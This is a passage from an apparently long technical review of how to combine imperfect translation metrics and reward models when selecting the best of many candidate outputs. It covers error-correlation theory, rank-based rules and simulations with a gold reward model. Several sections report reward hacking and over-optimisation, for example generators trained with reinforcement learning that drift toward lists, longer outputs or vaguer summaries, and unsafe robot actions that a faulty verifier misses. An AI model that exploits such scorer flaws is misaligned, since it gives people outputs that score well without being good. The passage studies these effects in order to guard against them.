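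Using fewer pseudo-references seems to do little harm. Soetedjo and colleagues used a much smaller translation model, kept 256 candidates and varied the number of pseudo-references. MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 7.23 points with 4 pseudo-references, 7.96 with 32 and 8.00 with 256. BLEU was lower than without MBR decoding in all three settings and fell furthest with 4 pseudo-references, the only setting in which chrF also fell. These pseudo-references were ordinary samples, whereas in a two-step ensemble they are the candidates selected using the QE metrics. Any error that this filter tends to select is therefore also more common among the pseudo-references used to measure agreement in the second step.

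The order of the steps also matters. When the filter keeps 32 candidates (N = 32), it removes the one it ranks 33rd, even if every reference-based metric would rank that candidate first. In the commercially usable procedures, MetricX-QE is the only metric used in the filter for ten of the language pairs. Using it to discard the worst three quarters of a pool selects less strongly for its errors than using it to pick the winner, because a candidate can survive the filter without an extreme error in its favour. This difference is much smaller at N = 4.

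Resource demands are a bigger obstacle for chat assistants than for translation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes reward-model ensembles as prohibitively resource-intensive in practice and notes that training a good reward model takes resources similar to those for a base language model. Translation researchers can download a dozen trained metrics, so they mainly need resources to run them.

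### Unequal weights and other alternatives

Instead of giving each metric an equal vote, one could fit the weights to data. In 2022, Fernandes and colleagues did this for translation with tuned rerankers, which combine several scores using weights fitted on development data. Weights fitted to another automatic metric will favour whatever agrees with that metric, even where it is wrong. Fitting to human ratings avoids this but is expensive. The best weights probably also differ between languages, as chrF's results on Chinese and Malayalam suggest.

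In work on evaluation, MetaMetrics-MT (2024) tunes a combination of metrics to human preferences, and *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) makes the weights depend on the source sentence. MintAdjust, from Pombal and colleagues, uses the scores of other metrics to predict what a compromised metric's score should be. It is trained on translations by systems that the compromised metric did not influence, according to Slator's *Unbabel Tackles Metric Bias in AI Translation*.

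However, weights fitted to ordinary translations may not suit selection, because a metric can be accurate on typical output and still be easy to exploit. Equal weights can't adapt to such a metric, but they avoid giving it extra influence for its accuracy on typical output.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) replaces the usual scores with "contrastive round-robin voting" among the candidates. The University of Amsterdam team reports a much higher correlation with human judgements than standard quality-aware decoding achieves. A round robin resembles the head-to-head contests in Condorcet's election method. The system differs from the 2024 ensembles both in its voting rule and in its use of sequential sampling to generate candidates.

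Soetedjo and colleagues use a single metric instead of an ensemble. They call combinations of QE and MBR metrics "external workarounds" and try to clean up the single metric's scores. MBR decoding produces a table of scores with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. Their method, SVD-MBR, standardises the scores and applies singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as a sum of layers. Each entry in a layer is the product of one number for its candidate and one for its pseudo-reference. The method rebuilds the table from the strongest few layers and picks the candidate with the best average score, as in standard MBR decoding.

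When the selection metric is neural, they report substantial gains on other metrics. Results are weaker with lexical metrics. The method should help most with erratic scores, such as when one pseudo-reference gives a bad candidate a high score. It is less suited to consistent errors. If a metric doesn't penalize a wrong year, it overrates a candidate containing one by a similar amount against most pseudo-references. This error is close to a single layer, so it may survive the filtering along with the real agreement. A second metric that does penalize the wrong year could still lower the candidate's rank.

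## What theory predicts about combining imperfect metrics

Averaging several metrics should improve selection because some of their errors cancel. The size of the improvement depends mainly on whether the metrics make the same errors and how often their errors are extreme.

The option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than that estimate, an effect called the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for unbiased estimates. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. So on average the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

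In the examples that Ben-Haim takes from Smith and Winkler, the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.54 with ten. With 128 it is too high by about 2.6. The overestimate shrinks if the options differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54, not 0.22, for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. In that case, the winner is still the best option 73% of the time.

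Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. This makes the forecast more realistic, but if every candidate's score shrinks by the same proportion, the same candidate still wins, and choosing a better one requires smaller errors in the estimates.

An error that affects all candidates equally does no harm because it doesn't change their order. For example, a metric might underrate every translation of a long sentence by the same amount. Shared errors do harm when several metrics overrate the same candidate.

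### A model with correlated errors

Suppose that each metric's score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The errors are normal with variance s², they average zero, and they don't depend on quality. The errors that any two metrics make on the same candidate have correlation r. If k metrics are averaged, the variance of the remaining error is:

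error variance = s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

The part of the error that all the metrics share, r × s², survives in full. Averaging divides only the rest by k.

Call the result v. The averaged scores then have variance 1 + v, so the highest of 128 is about 2.6 × √(1 + v). Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + v) of that variance, and on average the same share of the winning score is real:

expected quality of the pick = 2.6 / √(1 + v)

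An unselected candidate has an expected quality of 0, and a perfect metric would achieve 2.6. With s² = 1, the model gives these figures:

| Metrics averaged | Correlation r | Error variance v | True quality of the pick | Excess in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.09 | 1.15 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
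| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.48 | 0.25 |

The last column is the metric bias. Ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5 do slightly worse than two independent ones, and adding more metrics with the same correlation can at best match those two. Independence of errors therefore matters more than the number of metrics. A seventh metric may add almost nothing if it comes from a family that already has several members, while a less accurate metric of a different design may add a lot.

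If two metrics have independent errors and the second has more than three times the error variance of the first, averaging their scores is worse than using the first alone. Standardising the scores first raises this threshold to a little over four times.

An error variance of 1 is an optimistic assumption, because it implies a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Kovacs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 for XCOMET-XL on Chinese–English, though that was measured against human scores, which also contain errors. With s² = 8, which implies a correlation of a third, the pick's expected quality is 0.87 with one metric, 1.12 with ten at r = 0.5 and 1.94 with ten independent ones. Combining metrics helps more when they are less accurate, but most of the gain still depends on their independence.

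If an outside metric's errors have the same correlation of 0.5 with the errors of the selection metrics, and s² = 1, the model predicts that the outside metric will score the single metric's pick at 2.76 on average and the ten-metric pick at 3.13. The ensemble's apparent advantage is 0.37, but its real advantage is 0.25. Evaluating with a different metric removes only part of the bias, and here the remaining bias favours the ensemble.

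No rule for combining metrics can correct a flaw they all share. Similarly, a spam page that most search engines rank too high still ranks too high when their rankings are combined.

### When more candidates do harm

In this model a larger pool always helps. The expected top draw rises from 2.6 with 128 candidates to 3.2 with 1,000, so the expected quality of a single metric's pick rises from 1.84 to 2.29. Combining ten correlated metrics with 128 candidates achieves less than that. If real metrics behaved like this, drawing more samples would often be a simpler remedy than building an ensemble.

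The result depends on how the errors are distributed. A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so an output one point lower in quality is far less likely to reach the same high score. Other distributions have much heavier tails. If the probability density falls with the fourth power of the error's size, an error of 11 is only about a third less likely than an error of 10, and an error of 101 is only 4% less likely than an error of 100. Beyond some point, a higher score is then evidence of a larger error and almost no evidence of higher quality.

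*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. It proves that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of the accepted outputs back to the unselected average, even though their scores keep rising. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without bound.

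*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding results for best-of-N selection when quality has a maximum. With normal errors, the selected output's quality approaches that maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of size, it levels off above the average. With heavier-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

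They also simulated pools of up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, quality peaked and then fell within that range, however strongly the scores correlated with quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test that shows steady improvement up to 128 candidates therefore can't rule out a decline at 1,000.

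A larger pool can do harm even when errors are normal rather than heavy-tailed, if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Suppose that 90% of the candidates are sound translations with a quality of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1. The other 10% are fluent inventions with a quality of −3 and an error with standard deviation 4, because the metric sometimes penalises them heavily and sometimes rates them very highly. Inventions make up about a quarter of the candidates scoring above 3 and 99% of those scoring above 5. A pool of 20 has less than a 5% chance of containing an invention that scores above 5, but a pool of 1,000 has a 90% chance, and such an invention will nearly always have the highest score.

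Gui and colleagues show that if a scorer's errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of quality, the quality of its pick tends towards that level as the pool grows, even if that level is below the pool's average. Some of their simulated scorers ended up making worse picks than random choice. A scorer can fail in this way and still be fairly accurate overall, as one whose picks got worse had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

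Evidence from actual reward models suggests that errors that depend on quality are a more realistic worry than heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Such light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it. Gao and colleagues had still observed over-optimisation in their simulations, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors there probably depended on quality.

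Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. These results suggest that larger pools sometimes do harm, but uncommonly and mostly in particular kinds of output, although translation metrics may behave differently from either set of reward models.

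### How far ranks help

Converting a single metric's scores to ranks doesn't change which candidate best-of-N selects, because best-of-N already uses only the order of the scores. The candidate with the most extreme error wins whether its score is 30 or has been compressed to 0.999. For the same reason, a metric whose scores can't go above 1 is still vulnerable to extreme errors.

Averaging ranks instead of scores can make a large difference when there are several metrics. Suppose that, on five metrics with a common scale, a good candidate scores 2 on each, while a mediocre one scores 0 on four and, through a freak error, 30 on the fifth. The mediocre candidate wins on average score, by 6 to 2. In a pool of 128, where rank 0 is best, it would rank about 64th on four metrics and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 51, while the good candidate would rank near the top on all five.

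Averaging raw scores protects much less against heavy-tailed errors, because one very large error can dominate the sum. In an extreme case, when the errors are independent and follow the same Cauchy distribution, the average of any number of them has the same distribution as a single error, so adding metrics does not reduce the error.

A poor candidate can rank well overall only if it has errors in its favour on most of the metrics at once. If all candidates were equally good and the errors were independent, one in 128 would score in the top 1/128 on a given metric, but only one in 34 billion would do so on all five. Heavy-tailed errors can still determine the winner in an enormous pool, but practical pools are far smaller.

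This protection disappears when the metrics share the extreme errors. In the example with the inventions, averaging ten metrics with independent errors would cut the standard deviation of an invention's error from 4 to 1.3, and inventions would almost never win. Combining the metrics by rank would also help in that case. But if the fluency of the text misleads one metric, it may well mislead the rest, and then an invention ranks first on all ten lists.

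Ranks also hide large differences that are real, as they did with the online seller's message. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example of a trading program whose rewards are capped to avoid extreme values. With the cap, a huge loss counts no more than a moderate one, so the program has no added incentive to avoid it.

### Which rule suits which errors

If the errors are symmetric and all the metrics are equally accurate, averaging should do best. The table gives the expected quality of the pick with five metrics, again with 128 candidates and s² = 1, when each rule is applied to the scores:

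| Choose by | Independent errors | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one metric | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| average of five | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| median of five | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| second-worst of five | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| worst of five | 2.16 | 1.98 |

Replacing scores with ranks hardly changes the last three rows, because a candidate's median or worst rank nearly always comes from its median or worst score. It does change the average, because ranking counts every gap between neighbouring candidates as one place. In a pool of 128, neighbours in the middle are about 0.02 standard deviations apart, while the best candidate is typically about a third of a standard deviation ahead of the second. rankAvg therefore loses some of the average's lead, and its advantage over rankMed may be very small. At r = 0.5, the four rules differ by less than 0.1, so an experiment would need many sentences to tell them apart.

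The differences grow when some of the metrics are faulty. Suppose two of the five reward short translations regardless of content. A good, full translation ranks 5, 5, 5, 100 and 100, and a poor, short one ranks 40, 40, 40, 10 and 10. The short one has the better average rank, 28 against 43, and also wins under rankMax and rank75q. Only rankMed selects the good translation, because it tolerates any fault confined to a minority of the metrics.

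rankMax is the right rule for a serious fault that only one metric detects. A candidate with a wrong year might rank first on four metrics and 120 on the fifth. Its average rank is 24, so a sound rival that ranks 25 on every metric loses to it under all the rules except rankMax. The larger the ensemble, the less a single warning affects the average.

The same property makes rankMax vulnerable to a useless metric, such as the one in the earlier example that exactly reversed the order of thirteen others. A metric that orders 128 candidates at random does less damage. If it is added to thirteen perfect metrics, rankMax picks about the eighth-best candidate on average, while rankAvg usually picks one of the best few. So rankMax makes sense only if a bad rank from any metric in the ensemble usually indicates a real fault.

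rank75q is a compromise. With five metrics, one useless metric has no veto, but a fault that two metrics detect still counts. With fourteen, the worst three ranks have no effect at all. It should do best when serious faults show up on several metrics but not on most of them, and when the ensemble contains a few unreliable members. Real ensembles probably have all of these problems to some degree, and the theory can't say which is the most common.

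### A simulation from drug discovery

Chemists faced the same problem when searching for new drugs. In virtual screening, a docking program fits each compound in a library into a model of a target protein, and a scoring function estimates how strongly the two would bind. The functions are inaccurate, so researchers began to combine several, a practice they call consensus scoring.

Wang and Wang (2001), in *How does consensus scoring work for virtual library screening?*, tested the idea in an idealised computer experiment. They made up a library of 5,000 compounds and assigned each a true binding strength. They simulated each scoring function's predictions by adding normally distributed random error to the true values. Because they knew the true values, they could count how many strong binders each method found.

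Combining scoring functions worked better than using any single one, because the mean of repeated measurements tends to be closer to the true value. Three or four functions were enough. Averaging ranks and averaging scores both worked better than voting, which selects the compound that appears near the top of the most functions' lists.

The finding that three or four metrics suffice agrees with the correlated-error model at r = 0, where four metrics give nearly two thirds of the improvement a perfect metric would bring. But the result for voting is weak evidence about rankMed or rank75q, because voting uses a fixed cutoff and ignores the order on either side of it. *Improving predicted protein loop structure ranking using a Pareto-optimality consensus method*, which applies these strategies to protein structures, describes voting as very sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

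The experiment's weak point is its treatment of errors. It gives each function a fresh random error, which assumes that the functions' mistakes are independent, the assumption most favourable to combining them. The errors also have no heavy tails and don't depend on the true value. Screening is also an easier test than translation because it keeps a list of promising compounds, while translation relies on the top candidate alone.

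Results with real scoring functions are less uniform. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Consensus Scoring Criteria for Improving Enrichment in Virtual Screening*, combined five functions on four protein targets, with ten known active compounds mixed with 990 others for each target. They concluded that a combination helps only if each function performs relatively well and the functions are distinctive. Both conditions are expected from the model, in which a very inaccurate metric can make the average worse and a closely correlated one adds little.

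*Application of Consensus Scoring and Principal Component Analysis for Virtual Screening* reports a search for compounds that bind to the enzyme BACE-1. The best single scoring function found 20 active compounds in the top 1% of the list. Pairs found between 18 and 24, groups of three found 22 or 23, and all four together found 24, the same as the best pair. Four of the six pairs found more than either of their members did alone, one found as many as its better member, and the sixth found one fewer than its better member.

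The correlations may not be stable. *Leveraging Consensus Docking Approaches for Human Mitochondrial Complexes I and III* compares the rankings that several functions produce for two proteins and finds that the pattern of agreement differs between them. One function agreed poorly with the others on the first protein but more closely on the second. If translation metrics vary in the same way between languages, an ensemble whose metrics make nearly independent errors for German could be much less diverse for Malayalam.

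## Simulations in which the true reward is known

A combination of scorers may pick better outputs or outputs that other scorers also overrate. These cases are hard to tell apart when nobody knows the candidates' true quality. Researchers who work on chat assistants avoid this problem by treating one large reward model's score as the true quality of a response, which they can then measure with one more run of that model.

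### A gold model in place of annotators

Gao and colleagues set up the design that later studies copied. Their gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts and labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N with a proxy as the scorer and checked the gold scores of the responses it selected.

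The design shows over-optimisation directly because every pick has both a proxy score and a gold score. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With human judges, each point on the gold curve would need a new round of annotation, which would have to be large because the differences are small.

For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple formula:

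gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from ordinary samples, which score zero on average, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The distance grows slowly with the size of the pool, from 1.96 for 128 candidates to 2.43 for 1,000 and 2.90 for 12,500. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 and tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where its predictions remained accurate.

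The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines gradually after that. If a proxy works best with 150 candidates, using 600 loses less than 3% of the gain over an unselected sample, and even using 12,500 keeps about 80% of it. A test with a few hundred candidates could easily miss over-optimisation that has already begun.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests that the best pool size depends mainly on the scorer, although the researchers compared only two generators.

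Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a larger pool always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the selection of responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may still give longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

These experiments used one proxy at a time. Later studies used the same or a similar design with ensembles, but they combined the models' scores instead of their ranks, so their results apply to the four rank rules only by analogy. Of the score-based rules, worst-case scoring is the most similar to rankMax. It values a response at the lowest score that any model gives it. The two rules can still disagree, because a reward model whose scores are generally lower than the others' will supply the lowest score for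 nearly every response, whereas under rankMax every model's ranks cover the same range.

### Five reward models and noisy labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble normally consisted of five proxies of the same size. The researchers trained these from the same pretrained network on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

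In one version of the experiment, the researchers also added label noise by mislabelling 25% of the training comparisons. They did this because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, while a gold model always gives the same comparison the same label.

They tried three ways to combine the scores. Mean optimisation averages them. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

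uncertainty-weighted score = mean − λ × variance of the scores

For best-of-N, λ = 0.5 worked best, though most reasonable values did well. An invented example shows how the rules differ:

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| R | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.1 | 0.86 |

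Q has a higher mean than P because one model gives it an extreme score, and the other two rules correct this. But the uncertainty penalty also puts R below P, even though all five models score R higher than P. None of the four rank rules can produce that error, because a candidate that ranks ahead of another on every metric never gets a worse combined rank.

Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Without label noise, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies had final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and this gain rose to as much as about 75% with label noise. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted selection showed no over-optimisation in this range, but mean optimisation did when the labels were noisy.

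The 75% gain compares the methods at the largest pool, where over-optimisation could lower a single proxy's result the most. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a loss that a smaller pool would also have avoided. Percentages of a reward score also depend on where zero falls on the scale, so they don't measure how much better a reader would find the responses.

The mean's failure doesn't imply that rankAvg would also fail. In the example, P has a better average rank than Q because four of the five models score it higher. Using ranks would have helped if individual proxies gave extreme scores, but not if several proxies overrated the same responses. The final gold scores don't show which of these happened.

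In a second set of experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the generator to score highly. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Training on the mean therefore seems to have led the generator to responses that some proxies overrated and others didn't, which is the kind of error that ranks limit.

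The conservative rules didn't fully prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning on their own, but they did when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

Ensembles of four proxies did clearly better than ensembles of three, but a fifth usually added little. In the simulated search for drug compounds, the gains levelled off at a similar ensemble size. The ensembles also kept an advantage with the largest proxies and with different amounts of training data.

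The label noise probably made the test easier for ensembles than real annotation would. Coste and colleagues mislabelled comparisons regardless of the responses' content. Human annotators can consistently favour an irrelevant feature, such as length, and every model trained on their choices may then learn to reward it.

### When every member makes the same error

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data. No gold model had produced the labels, so the true reward was not strictly known. They evaluated the results mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the ensemble, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data.

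The researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into two kinds of five-member ensemble: pretrain ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs, and finetune ensembles, whose members share one pretraining run, as the proxies in Coste and colleagues' study do.

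On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also scored its picks higher than models from other runs did, and this gap did not disappear with larger models. Agreement between closely related scorers is therefore weak evidence that a pick is good.

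Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores by mean, median, lowest score, and mean minus standard deviation. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so it can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. If five models add different constants, the median and the lowest score become meaningless. Before combining the scores, the researchers therefore changed the training to keep them close to zero. Ranks don't need this correction, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the responses.

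With the largest reward models and the mean rule, the main judge preferred the selected summary to an unselected one in these proportions:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The choice of models mattered more than the choice of rule. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the lowest score performed worst overall, although conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean on summaries when the reward models were small. The second judge also scored both kinds of ensemble above single models on summaries and dialogue. It scored pretrain ensembles higher than the other kind on summaries, but the differences between the two on dialogue were not statistically significant.

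These results seem to conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, in which the mean was the weakest of the three rules under noise. Pool size may explain much of the conflict. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 candidates, far fewer than the 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' work, and added no artificial noise. Their results are probably the better guide to a translation pool of 128, where extreme errors are less likely. The correlated-error model also predicts small differences between rules for a pool of that size.

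Ensembles did not prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, which moves outputs much further from ordinary samples than best-of-N does. Eisenstein and colleagues found several features that became more common, or less so, whether they trained the generator on the ensemble's mean score or on a single member's:

- In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies took the form of a list. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
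- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they had in common with the original.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

The researchers tracked these features only for the mean. A median or worst-case rule would probably have done little better, since the ensemble members rewarded the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a useful warning when two responses are close in quality, but that it underestimates uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction.

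Translation ensembles are more varied than these, but many of their neural metrics also learned from the same human ratings.

### Using one scorer more cautiously

The language models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for protection that needs fewer computing resources, and some of their methods still use ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles whose members are either small output layers on a shared network or small trainable additions to it, called LoRA adapters. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than the ones with separate output layers.

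Other methods need only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* takes a pessimistic approach, lowering the score of responses that look unfamiliar. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse on unusual responses, so its error indicates how far a response is from the typical ones. The selector multiplies this error by a weight, subtracts it from the reward, and picks the response with the highest result. Eisenstein and colleagues had recommended research on methods that measure distance from the preference data, which disagreement among models doesn't measure reliably.

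The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and questions with known answers, so the true reward was whether the answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best pool size and at 512 candidates:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
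| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The network had trained only on GSM8K questions, where the combination worked best. On the harder sets, adding the reward model to the penalty lowered accuracy, much as a very poor metric can make an ensemble worse. The penalty also favours responses in the requested format, so part of the gain may come from format rather than better reasoning.

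Another option, soft selection, picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance, so that one overrated response doesn't always win. Gui and colleagues compared a rank-based version with their own method, which limits the pool size. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than the average answer. If not, they used the same prompts to choose a smaller pool and measured the benefit on the other half.

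Compared with always choosing from 32 candidates, the limit raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points, and soft selection raised it by 0.68. In the six model-task combinations with a faulty top end, both methods raised it by about 9 points. Even a large reward model can fail this way. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, and its picks on code were worse than an unselected answer.

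The check was very good at predicting where a smaller pool would help, but the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. The spread of the raw scores was not a useful predictor. The check and the ranking accuracy both require answers of known quality, which a deployed system may not have.

Neither paper includes an ensemble in its main experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* mainly compares its method with ordinary best-of-N and with other versions of the penalty, and Gui and colleagues compare their limit with soft selection. The two papers' results therefore don't show whether one reward model used cautiously matches five models combined. A developer could also apply Gui and colleagues' check to an ensemble's combined ranking, because the check uses only the order of the candidates.

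### Robot actions and a faulty simulator

The true reward can also come from a simulator. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence, scores it for safety and progress on the task, and picks the one with the best average of the two scores.

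The researchers put deliberate errors into the verifier. In one version, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The same simulator without these errors supplied the true score of each selected movement.

To isolate the unsafe choices that the verifier had failed to detect, they also tried a stricter rule that discards every candidate with a predicted safety violation and then picks the remaining one with the most progress. With errors in object positions, this rule made 95 unsafe choices when it had 5 candidates per decision and 161 when it had 75 candidates for the same decisions. The verifier had predicted no violation in any of these cases, so no rule that relies on its predictions alone could have removed them. The same limit applies to rankMax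 when every metric misses a fault.

Larger pools still helped slightly overall. Across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free verifier, 75 candidates gave 49.8% and 4.5%. Faulty verifiers therefore gave about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. The paper also reports cases in which larger pools made results much worse, such as a handover task in which completion fell from 50% to 10%, but the researchers selected these examples because they showed the effect, and individual tasks had only ten attempts per setting.

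Soft selection helped modestly. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were similar when the arm responded too strongly and smaller when there were errors in object positions. No single degree of randomness was best in every case.

Changing the weights of the safety and progress scores gave mixed results. In the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, the new weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 and cut attempts with a violation from 6 to 2. Across the 57 cases not used for fitting, with the same kind of error, the new weights barely changed safe completion, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, they worsened both safety and completion. With errors in object positions, they raised safe completion but also violations,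 even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same cases. Both scores come from one faulty simulator, so changing their balance adds no independent evidence. The main experiments don't include an ensemble of verifiers with different errors.

### When the gold model is wrong

In the robot study, soft selection with a faulty verifier reached 53.0% safe completion, compared with 49.8% for ordinary best-of-N with an error-free verifier. The difference may be due to chance. It may also arise because the true score covers only the next five control steps, which makes it a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

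Gold reward models have a similar limitation, because they are trained networks and make errors. If the gold model and the proxies overrate the same responses, selecting those responses raises both scores, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from applying outside the simulation. They built all their reward models on the GPT-3 family, so some shared errors are likely. They also point out that the design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

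Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in reinforcement learning, where they detected more reward hacking with PaLM 2 as the judge than with the judge trained on the ensemble's own preference data. Simulations may therefore understate over-optimisation, and may also overstate the benefit of an ensemble if the gold model shares the errors that remain after averaging. On the other hand, some of the proxies were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the gold model, which probably made them easier to exploit than a good modern scorer.

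The mathematics and code experiments use questions with known answers, so they do not rely on a fallible gold model. Translations cannot be checked against an answer key in this way, because a sentence can have many correct translations.

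## Experiments scored by metrics left out of the ensemble

Translations have no single correct answer to check against, but researchers can choose candidates with some metrics and evaluate the chosen translations with others. A gain that appears only on the metrics used for selection is probably metric bias, while a gain on the other metrics may be partly real.

Kovacs and colleagues ran this test on a large scale. They selected translations with each individual metric and with each ensemble, then scored all the results with fourteen metrics. For the scoring, the reference-based metrics compared the chosen translations with human references instead of pseudo-references.

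### Single metrics

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 14 language pairs. Each row is a way of choosing the translation, and each column is a metric that scores it. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the others.

| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
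| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
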